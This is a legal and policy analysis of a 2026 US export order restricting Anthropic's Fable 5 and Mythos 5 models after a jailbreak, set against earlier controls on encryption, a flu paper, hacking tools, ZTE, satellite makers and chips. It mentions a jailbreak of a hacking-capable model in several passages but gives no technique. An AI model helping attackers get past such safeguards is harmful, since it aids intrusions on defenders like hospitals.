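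The government could distinguish *Fikre* by arguing that Anthropic's new classifier and commitments had removed the reason for the order. Courts sometimes find a case moot after the government backs down. Judge Richard Leon, of the court where Legion sued, did so in a challenge to a proposed "Anti-Weaponization Fund" after the Justice Department backed away from it. NTD's *Judge Says Challenge to ‘Anti-Weaponization Fund’ Is Moot as DOJ Backs Away* reports that he had pressed the government's lawyer about President Trump's continued public support for the fund. Legion had a reasonable argument for continuing, but it would have had to pay for months of litigation over a model it could already use.

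### Why a developer might prefer to negotiate

Anthropic had already sued the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In October, the company asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider a split ruling for the Pentagon in that dispute, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. But Rozenshtein thought the export order had a more plausible legal basis than the Pentagon's action, so Anthropic had less reason to expect a quick win.

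A lawsuit might also have delayed the return of the models. Anthropic would have been suing the officials who could grant a licence or withdraw the requirement, and it will need to deal with them again over future models. On the day Legion sued, Anthropic referred reporters to a statement saying it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

Both sides also had something to lose from a ruling. A decision that hosted access is an export would have exposed every American developer with foreign customers to the same risk, while the opposite decision would have taken away Commerce's quickest way of restricting a model. Rozenshtein noted that both sides wanted a fast settlement, the government because a long ban could damage confidence in American AI.

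Settlements like this leave the legal questions unresolved. Rulings tend to come from disputes over restrictions that stay in place, such as a standing rule or a listing that lasts for years. Changji Esquel, for example, was still on the Entity List two years after Commerce put it there. An American developer that can get its product back in weeks by making commitments will usually do so, and its customers' lawsuits will then probably become moot. The next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling on what Commerce can lawfully demand, though it can use Anthropic's settlement as a guide to what Commerce wants.

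## When have governments controlled software or knowledge for safety reasons?

Governments applied export controls to software and written knowledge long before the June 12 letter. In the 1990s the United States restricted encryption programs. In 2012 the Netherlands required a licence for a scientific paper about a flu virus, and in 2013 a group of mostly Western states agreed to control hacking tools. In all these cases, as with Fable 5, most of the people who wanted what was restricted had good reasons.

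### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996 the US State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence under arms export law. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide their communications from American intelligence agencies.

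Companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all. American customers could buy versions with 128-bit keys, which nobody could break that way.

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why, so no court decided whether posting a program online was an export.

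At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Under the department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), putting encryption software on the internet then counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions. The publisher had to check that the computer requesting a copy was in the United States, and the recipient had to acknowledge the export rules, but nobody had to prove their nationality. In June 2026 Anthropic had no comparable rule specifying which checks would be enough.

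### Bernstein and Junger

Exporters could seldom challenge an export decision in court unless they claimed a constitutional right, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). Daniel Bernstein made such a claim after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley.

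A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher found that the rules forced researchers to get permission before publishing, gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. She ruled narrowly and did not claim that all software is speech. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, thought source code was mainly a way to control a computer.

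The Bernstein ruling lasted only a few months, because the court withdrew it to let a larger panel rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the larger panel never ruled. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) praised the Junger ruling in April 2000 as the first of its kind, Politech (2000), a technology policy mailing list, replied that Bernstein had come first but no longer stood. Lawyers can still use the reasoning in Bernstein, but no court has to follow it.

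Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. He also feared that the rules might stop him from accepting foreign students, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but would need a licence to export the same chapter electronically. Volunteers in Europe used this distinction in 1997 to rebuild PGP legally by scanning thousands of printed pages of its source code.

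Junger lost in the district court, which held that source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. On appeal, Chief Judge Boyce Martin disagreed because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. Commerce had since changed its rules, so the court in *Junger v. Daley* sent the case back to the district court without striking down the export controls.

The two cases protected code that people read, so they help a developer like Anthropic only modestly. Junger would be much more useful to an AI researcher who needed a licence to publish source code or a paper about a model.

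### What the encryption controls achieved

In January 2000, the U.S. Commerce Department allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a technical review. Programmers could post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Restrictions on exports to embargoed countries remained.

The controls probably gave American intelligence agencies some extra time before strong encryption became common abroad. For most of the 1990s, ordinary software sold abroad came with weak encryption, and most people use whatever their software provides. The controls did much less to stop determined adversaries, including those officials feared most, who could get PGP for free.

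Soon even amateurs could break the weak versions. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a 40-bit key protecting a web connection in eight days. Foreign customers had good reason to buy from suppliers not bound by US law. In 1996 a National Research Council committee estimated that the controls affected at least a few hundred million dollars of American revenue a year.

Some of the damage outlasted the rules. Software makers had built "export-grade" encryption into their products, and many never removed it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some browsers and websites to use it. Americans were therefore exposed to a weakness the government had intended for foreigners.

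The encryption controls failed mainly because programs such as PGP were easy to copy and could not be recalled. A hosted model can be withdrawn, as Anthropic showed when it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 within hours. A licence requirement can therefore work on a hosted model in a way it never could on a free program. However, it cannot stop foreign customers from switching suppliers, and according to Anthropic, a Chinese model could already find the flaws in Amazon's report.

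### A flu paper that needed a licence

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. As few as five mutations were enough, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Critics worried that terrorists might follow the published method, or that a less careful laboratory might repeat the experiment and let the virus escape.

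Fouchier's team sent its paper to the American journal *Science*. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended removing certain details before publication, but it had no legal power to insist, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. The board dropped its objection in March 2012 after seeing a revised version. Fouchier still needed permission from his own government.

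Dutch officials turned to export law because they saw a licence as "the only instrument available", Van der Bruggen (2015) recalls in *Gain-of-Function Debate*. A 2009 European Union regulation restricted exports of highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for making them, and the government reasoned that sending the manuscript to *Science* would export that technology from the EU. State Secretary Henk Bleker told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that requiring a licence was not a ban on publication.

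According to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017), no European government had demanded an export licence for a scientific manuscript before. Exporting without one could bring six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier at first said he did not need one, then applied under protest. Officials discussed the risks with scientists and security experts from several countries at a closed meeting, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June.

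### What the Dutch courts decided

Erasmus went to court to challenge the government's right to demand a licence. It relied on two exceptions in the EU regulation, for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain.

The district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments on 20 September 2013. It reasoned that the work was not basic research because making the virus airborne was a practical goal. It also found that the study was new because it identified the particular genetic changes needed, and took the fact that *Science* was willing to publish it as support. The court added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, since letting them do so would weaken international efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons.

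The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this judgment in mid-2015 (reported dates range from 18 June to 15 July). It held that Erasmus had suffered no harm for a court to put right, since Erasmus had asked for a licence and received one. The government therefore should not have considered the complaint, and the lower court should not have ruled on it. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could require a licence for it.

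The Dutch government told parliament in October 2015 that the ruling left the export control system in place, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2015). That was correct, but the ruling did not endorse the system, and it set aside the only judgment that had. Scientists generally assumed that they still needed a licence. Van der Bruggen said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that a researcher who objected would have to sue either before applying for a licence or after being refused one.

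By cooperating, Fouchier lost the chance to get a court ruling on whether he had needed to apply for permission, much as Legion's case over Fable 5 ended once Anthropic had resolved its dispute with Commerce. To get a ruling, he would have had to withhold his paper, perhaps for years, or publish it without permission and risk prison. A government that eventually grants permission may never have to prove that it had the right to require an application.

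A second problem, according to Enemark, is that Dutch officials could choose only between full publication and censorship. He proposes a licence for "targeted export", which would let the researchers send the complete paper to named scientists who needed it. But any recipient could forward the paper. Targeted export would work much better for a hosted model, because a trusted customer has no copy to pass on. Commerce did something similar on 26 June when it let named institutions use Mythos 5.

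The Dutch case also shows a limitation of list-based controls. Fouchier told CIDRAP News that the 2013 ruling would not affect his planned work on H7N9, another dangerous flu virus, because the EU regulation did not mention it. Scientists could tell from the list which viruses were controlled, but a virus could be dangerous without being on it. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, questions whether trade controls are a suitable way to oversee risky research at all.

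### The first attempt to control hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members extended these controls to "intrusion software", meaning roughly software that gets past a device's defences to take data or make the device run someone else's commands. They were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, which used it against journalists and dissidents.

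The members controlled the tools for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, because that would have made anyone who took an infected laptop across a border an exporter. Each country then had to write these controls into its own law.

BIS published a draft American rule in May 2015 and gave the public two months to comment. The rule would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with few other exceptions, and BIS would generally have refused applications for products that supported attacks on undisclosed flaws. Security researchers objected strongly because they often need to show how an attacker would exploit a flaw in order to fix it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software.

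An American engineer who found a flaw in a German company's product might therefore have needed a licence to tell the company about it. She might have needed another to discuss it with an Indian colleague in the same office, because of the deemed export rule. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Attackers would not have applied for licences and would have kept sharing their methods.

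### How the drafting changed

BIS dropped the draft, and the United States renegotiated the agreed wording with the other Wassenaar members. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, joined the American delegation as a technical expert. The members accepted three main changes in 2017, which BIS describes in the notice of its 2021 rule.

The first change replaced the broad terms "operating" and "communicating with" intrusion software with "command and control", which better describes what an attacker does with it. The second excluded technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, so the American engineer could write to the German company without a licence. The third excluded products that only deliver basic software updates, because an updater also installs code on other people's machines.

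The new American rule came out in October 2021. According to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), Commerce wanted to ensure that US companies were not "fueling authoritarian practices". BIS created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception is narrower for government customers in countries of concern, and exporters cannot use it if they have reason to know the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission.

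BIS asked for comments again when it announced the rule in *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), and later delayed the start from January to March 2022. DLA Piper warned in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) that the licence exception depended so heavily on the facts of each sale that it would help with only a narrow range of exports.

The comments seem to have prevented a serious mistake. The officials who wrote the 2015 draft were trying to stop spyware and apparently did not realise how much ordinary defensive work fit the same description. The June 12 letter had a more extreme form of the same defect. It barred a Canadian engineer from using Fable 5 to find flaws in her own hospital's software, and Commerce had not asked anyone outside government how defenders used the model.

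But consultation was slow. Almost eight years passed between the Wassenaar entry and the American rule, and the spyware trade grew in the meantime. A government that believes a model is dangerous today cannot wait that long, which is a fair argument for temporary powers. The need for speed is a weaker argument for starting with the broadest possible order, since by June 2026 BIS had a published rule with tested exclusions for defensive work and could have copied them into its letter.

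### Comparing the three with the June 12 letter

| Case | Could people copy the item freely? | Were the rules public? | What triggered the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Yes, once anyone had posted it | Yes, though until 1996 they were unclear about posting online | The type and strength of the software |
| H5N1 paper | Yes, once *Science* had published it | Yes, but nobody had applied them to a manuscript before | A virus on the EU's list |
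| Intrusion software | Partly, since exploits spread easily but vendors sold spyware to chosen customers | Yes, and BIS changed them after public comment | The tool's function, with exceptions depending on the user and purpose |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, because the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled | The statute and regulations were public, but the new requirement came in a private letter | Formally the two models, though officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct |

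Copying affects how urgent a control is as well as whether it can work. Dutch officials had to decide before publication because they could not have taken the paper back afterwards. With a hosted model, the government can tighten or loosen access from one day to the next. Delay can still do harm, because an attacker keeps any answers the model has already given, but officials who begin with a limited restriction can impose a stricter one later.

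The public rules did not always give fair warning. Zimmermann could not be sure whether posting PGP counted as an export, and Fouchier had no reason to expect that his manuscript would count as one. But other programmers and virologists could read the same rules and judge whether their own work was covered. Other AI developers could learn from the June 12 letter only that Commerce had objected to two of Anthropic's models.

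None of the three controls depended on whether the maker had behaved responsibly. Van der Bruggen pointed out that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking any safety rules for his research. He needed a licence anyway because the virus was on the list, and a more careless laboratory with an unlisted virus would not have needed one. The 2021 rule comes closest to a conduct test because it covers what an exporter knows about its customer's plans, but that knowledge concerns a particular sale, not the exporter's general approach to safety.

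The Dutch case is probably the government's most useful precedent. Dutch officials also faced an urgent risk with few legal tools, and they applied an old export rule to something nobody had treated as an export before. But the virus was on a published list, and they decided on Fouchier's application within the same month. They also let him publish without promises about his future research, whereas Commerce obtained commitments from Anthropic that covered models the company had not yet built.

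## When have export restrictions been aimed at one company?

The controls on encryption, the flu virus and hacking tools applied to anyone who handled those items. The US government has also acted against individual companies, usually because they had broken export law or because they made something officials wanted to keep out of China. It normally gave companies accused of breaking the law written charges and a chance to answer them, while those that only made a sensitive product received a letter telling them to get a licence.

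### ZTE's broken settlement

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, illegally supplied American equipment to Iran for years. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations of the EAR and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order, which would have barred ZTE from taking part in American exports and others from supplying it with them, but suspended the order on condition that ZTE obeyed the law and told the truth. According to Orrick's *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018), ZTE also accepted an independent monitor and a programme of audits.

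The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reason to insist on honesty, since 96 of the violations involved obstructing the investigation, according to its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. In early 2016, ZTE formed a team of employees to destroy or alter records of its Iranian business and threatened each of them with a penalty of about $150,000 for revealing it.

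The suspended ban came into force because of a smaller lie, about staff discipline. ZTE had told the US government in two letters that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand. All but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses, which ZTE had said it would cut.

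BIS notified ZTE on 13 March that it proposed to activate the ban, and ZTE replied three days later. The company asked why it would risk a penalty that would "effectively destroy" it just to avoid reprimanding some staff and docking their bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait for an internal investigation. BIS answered that more time would not make the false statements true, and activated the full ban on 15 April in a 14-page order explaining its reasons.

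BIS gave ZTE's conduct as its reason for the restrictions, concluding that the company was unable or unwilling to be a trustworthy recipient of American goods, software and technology. It did not have to show that any particular phone or router was dangerous. Officials later complained in similar terms about Anthropic's attitude to safety, but ZTE had admitted breaking export law and had agreed in advance to the penalty for doing so again.

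The ban covered even off-the-shelf components and commercial software, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), an alert from the law firm Wiley. ZTE's smartphones used Qualcomm chips, and American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in its products, as JD Supra reports. In May ZTE told investors that it had stopped its main operations.

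### How ZTE bargained its way back

President Trump intervened on 13 May, writing on Twitter that he and China's President Xi Jinping were working to give ZTE "a way to get back into business, fast". His reasons were unrelated to whether ZTE had started telling the truth. He wrote that too many Chinese jobs had been lost, and the next day he linked the matter to the trade deal the two countries were negotiating.

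Commerce and ZTE signed a new settlement in June. ZTE had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and put another $400 million into escrow, an account held by a bank, within 90 days. It also had to replace its board and senior managers, and to pay for a compliance team that BIS chose and that reported to BIS. ZTE met the payment terms, and BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, about three months after imposing it. The company lost roughly $1 billion in 2018, much of it because of the fine.

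The Senate tried to restore the ban through the annual defence bill, but the final version only restricted federal agencies' use of ZTE equipment. Senators from both parties thought the President had traded away a law enforcement decision. The administration could reply that it had obtained a very large fine and much closer supervision without destroying a company that employed tens of thousands. That is a fair defence of the settlement, but it doesn't explain why the President announced the result he wanted before Commerce had negotiated the terms.

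The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) put ZTE on probation for ten years. If ZTE broke a condition, BIS could take the money held in escrow and impose a new ten-year ban. ZTE could at least look up its obligations and the penalty for breaking them, whereas the terms set for Anthropic in 2026 were vague and largely undisclosed.

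### Loral, Hughes and the Chinese rockets

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed just after launch, destroying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. Loral led a review of the accident, partly because insurers wanted to know whether the rocket was safe to use again. The reviewers' report reached the Chinese without the State Department's permission. Another American satellite maker, Hughes, had helped investigate a January 1995 Long March failure.

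American officials worried because satellite rockets have much in common with ballistic missiles. The State Department alleged that the companies had transferred technology that could help China build better missiles. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, said that an employee had sent the report by mistake and that the company had then told the State Department, according to The Washington Times (2002). Defence officials saw a motive for the companies to help, since more reliable Chinese rockets would make launches cheaper to insure. A single failure could cost insurers $300 million or more.

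The penalties came years later, in January 2002, when Loral agreed to a $14 million fine, payable over seven years without interest. Energy Daily (2002) reported that Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges and that the Justice Department dropped its own investigation. The U.S. Department of State's agreement with Loral added a $6 million penalty, which the company could meet by spending the money on compliance.

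Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, took longer to settle. In December 2002 the State Department sent them a letter listing 123 alleged violations and put the case before an administrative judge. They settled in March 2003 for $32 million and admitted many of the violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology*. Only $20 million of this was cash. The other $12 million was credit for past and future spending on compliance, SpaceDaily reports, and each company had to appoint an outsider to oversee its compliance.

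In both cases, officials cited the company's conduct as the reason for the restrictions, and the company bargained over the outcome. Both companies also had time to see and contest the accusations, but the six or seven years this took would be too long if officials were trying to stop a danger rather than punish past conduct.

Many in Congress thought the government had been too lenient. Schwartz was the largest individual contributor to President Clinton's 1996 re-election campaign, and he had lobbied for looser controls on satellite exports to China. In February 1998, while prosecutors were still investigating Loral, Clinton let the company launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket. The administration said the launch served the national interest. The prosecutors never charged Loral.

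### The law that followed

Congress responded in October 1998 with a law covering the whole industry, including companies that had never worked with a Chinese rocket. Clinton had moved control of commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department only a few years earlier, but from March 1999 the State Department controlled them as munitions. An American manufacturer then needed State Department approval to discuss a satellite's technical design with a customer in France.

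American companies' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from more than 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% over the next decade. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that the controls cost American manufacturers $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a government survey of the space industry, companies attributed roughly $600 million a year in lost foreign sales to the controls between 2003 and 2006.

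The estimates differ partly because it is hard to separate the law's effect from other changes in the industry. The telecommunications boom ended around 2000 and several satellite ventures went bankrupt, so there were fewer orders for all manufacturers. European manufacturers were also improving and might have taken business from the Americans even without the law.

But American companies clearly lost some sales because of the controls. A French manufacturer, Alcatel, advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and China bought and launched them. The survey's figure seems the safer of the two because it is based on sales that companies thought they had lost, not on the industry's whole decline. It could still be too high, because the companies wanted looser rules and had reason to exaggerate, or too low, because they could not count foreign customers who never approached them.

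In April 2012 the Defense and State departments recommended moving many satellites and components back to the Commerce Department's list, according to the Office of Space Commerce (2012). Congress allowed this the following year, and most commercial satellites moved back in 2014, though the restrictions on China stayed. The misconduct of two companies had shaped the rules for a whole industry for about 15 years, whereas a restriction on one company at least does not restrict its more careful competitors.

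### Nvidia's first letter

By the 2020s, BIS was imposing licence requirements on American chip companies by letter, without accusing them of wrongdoing. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that the company needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, including Hong Kong, and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, Fortune (2022) reported. Nvidia's competitor AMD received similar restrictions.

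The government said it was concerned about what the Chinese and Russian militaries might do with the chips. Nvidia had no hearing before it received the letter. Six weeks later, BIS published a general rule on advanced chips that also applied to Nvidia's competitors.

Because the rule was public, Nvidia could also design chips that complied with it. The company made slower chips for Chinese customers, and when BIS tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia made the H20 to stay within them. Critics saw this as evasion, though Nvidia could say it was selling what the government allowed.

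### The H20 and the revenue share

BIS closed off this option with another letter. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later said the requirement would last indefinitely. The company said in a regulatory filing (Nvidia, 2025) that officials were concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips.

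Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that Nvidia at first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion and that the government had also restricted AMD's MI308. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and orders it had already placed with suppliers. It was also unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next. These losses were so large partly because Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China and could not easily sell it elsewhere.

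In July the administration said it would grant licences after all. Lutnick described this as part of a trade agreement under which China would supply rare earth magnets. In August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from the sales. He said that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down.

Officials argued, reasonably, that the H20 was well behind Nvidia's best chips and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But this doesn't explain why the US Treasury should receive 15% of the price. If the H20 was too dangerous for a Chinese supercomputer in April, the payment didn't make it any safer.

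The payment was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had stated an "expectation" of receiving the money but had not published a regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). The company warned investors that such a request might expose it to lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nonetheless presented the arrangement as a model for other companies.

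The deal brought Nvidia only about $60 million from H20 sales under the licences it received in August 2025, according to its annual report. Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying the chip.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips, and began reviewing applications case by case if they met certain security requirements, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

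This time the government could collect through a tariff. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) puts the rate at 25% for advanced chips that companies import into the United States for customers elsewhere. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so if they pass through the United States on the way to China, the government can tax them as imports, which the Constitution permits. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says the tariff coincided with the new licensing rule.

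Nvidia bargained successfully for permission to sell the H200 to China, receiving a licence for small quantities in February 2026, but this did not win back the Chinese market. In November it was still forecasting no revenue from selling data centre computing chips there, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

### The design-software letters

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens dominate the market for electronic design automation software, which engineers use to lay out and test chips. In May 2025 BIS told each company that it needed a licence to supply certain software and technology to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere. The letters to Cadence and Siemens were dated 23 May, and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May.

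Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year while it worked out what the letter would cost (Synopsys, 2025). Later that year it told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China, but it did not give a figure for the damage.

According to Cadence's regulatory filing, which TipRanks quotes, BIS had found an "unacceptable risk" that the software would go to a Chinese military use or user. The rule BIS later cited against Anthropic uses the same phrase about the risk of diversion. BIS did not accuse the three companies of wrongdoing. In *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), Kirkland & Ellis writes that is-informed letters had usually named particular customers or destinations, and that treating all of China as a diversion risk was new.

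Kirkland & Ellis also thought the letters gave the administration leverage in its dispute with China over rare earth minerals. The firm predicted that officials might withdraw them if relations improved, and they did so within weeks. In June, China agreed to ease its export curbs on critical minerals and the United States agreed to remove some of its own controls. BIS rescinded the letters on 2 July.

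BIS also rescinded an is-informed letter it had sent to Enterprise Products, a pipeline company that exports oil and gas products, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). The software makers immediately began restoring their Chinese customers' access. Someone other than the companies had negotiated this outcome. The risk of military diversion can hardly have changed much in five weeks, so either officials had exaggerated it in May or they accepted it in July in return for minerals.

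On 28 July 2025, less than four weeks after withdrawing its letter, BIS announced a $95 million penalty against Cadence for illegal exports to Chinese organisations involved in developing military supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Cadence also settled a related criminal case. BIS had used the letter to restrict the product, and it used a separate penalty to punish the company once it had evidence of lawbreaking.

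Investigating misconduct can take so long that the restriction comes too late. In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that in November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated national security warnings. Commerce and the Justice Department defended their work, pointing out that they had checked the company's premises in June 2025 and Nvidia had stopped selling to it that month. Officials who fear an immediate danger therefore have some reason to prefer a letter.

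### What was new in June 2026

The June 12 letter to Anthropic came suddenly and without a hearing, as happened with the chip and software companies. Anthropic negotiated its way out, which was not unusual. The letter differed mainly in how many customers it affected, how it defined the product, and why officials sent it.

The chip letters restricted sales to China and a limited group of other countries, while the June 12 letter applied worldwide. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* contrasts the June 12 letter with the October 2022 chip rules. The Biden administration had presented those rules as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies while ordinary trade continued.

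Fable 5 was also already in public use, and Anthropic's customers lost it overnight because they had only hosted access and no copy to keep using. By contrast, a Chinese company that had bought A100 chips before August 2022 could keep running them. Design software already installed in China also kept working in 2025, although its makers could no longer supply updates.

The chip letters also contained a technical test, so Nvidia knew that a new chip would need a licence if it matched the H20's performance on certain measures. The June 12 letter set no threshold for hacking ability above which a model needed a licence, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could design a model to stay below one.

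Officials had probably not settled on such a level themselves. Forecast International points out that Trump's executive order of 2 June gave them 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and decide which models were advanced enough to need special treatment. Lutnick signed his letter ten days after the order.

The Anthropic case differed most from earlier ones in the government's reasons for acting. In the earlier cases, officials either accused a company of breaking export law, as with ZTE, Loral and Hughes, or made no complaint about its behaviour, as with the letters to Nvidia and the software makers. With Anthropic they combined the two approaches, citing the risk of military diversion in the letter and publicly blaming the company for how it handled the jailbreak. Nobody had accused it of violating the EAR. Much like ZTE, Anthropic faced a complaint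 about its trustworthiness, but it did not get the written findings and the chance to reply that ZTE received before its ban.

The government's best defence is that ZTE's lies were in the past, while a working jailbreak might help an attacker that same day. But BIS banned ZTE 33 days after notifying it, and even a much shorter version of that process would have required officials to write down what they thought Anthropic had done wrong. The government did at least seek concessions related to its concern. Anthropic promised to report jailbreaks and let officials test its safeguards, which addresses the danger of a model more directly than a share of Nvidia's revenue addresses the danger of a chip.

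## Do export controls reduce the risk, and at what cost?

An export control on an AI model makes people safer only if it stops attackers from getting help they could not easily get elsewhere. Whether the control is worth imposing depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do, how much of that harm the control would prevent, and what everyone else would lose because of it.

The value of an export order depends on how much of the expected loss it prevents. As a hypothetical example, suppose officials think a jailbreak has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. An order that prevents half of that loss is worth up to $50 million. If attackers can switch to a similar model and the order prevents only 2% of the loss, it is worth at most $2 million. Officials talked mostly about how dangerous Mythos was, but their critics' strongest argument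 was that the order prevented very little.

### What the government gained by acting quickly

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. That evening Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, used a script to send repeated requests to Fable 5, and he lost access at 9:59 pm. No ordinary regulation takes effect in under five hours. This speed would have been very valuable if criminals had been using the jailbreak to break into hospitals that night.

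But access ended quickly mainly because Anthropic hosted the model, and it could have switched the model off just as fast under any other legal order or by choice. Export law added the threat of prosecution. To act that fast, the government had to impose the controls before anyone had established how far the jailbreak went, and they then lasted 18 days. The National Law Review describes a pattern in which American restrictions on AI take effect immediately but are reversed slowly or through litigation.

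Officials turned to export controls because they had no obvious alternative once Anthropic declined to withdraw the model. The US government can order a manufacturer to recall a car with faulty brakes, but no comparable law covered AI models. The administration had partly created this gap. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, the White House had planned a 90-day window for testing advanced models' hacking abilities before release. It dropped the plan after industry leaders objected. The order President Trump signed on 2 June cut the window to 30 days and ruled out mandatory licensing.

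Another argument for acting early is that some harm is permanent. A company can restore a model after two weeks, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, so it can be sensible to accept a false alarm. This argument is strong when a pause does little harm, but it is weaker here because defenders used the same model, and a hospital that leaves a flaw unrepaired for two weeks may have its records stolen too.

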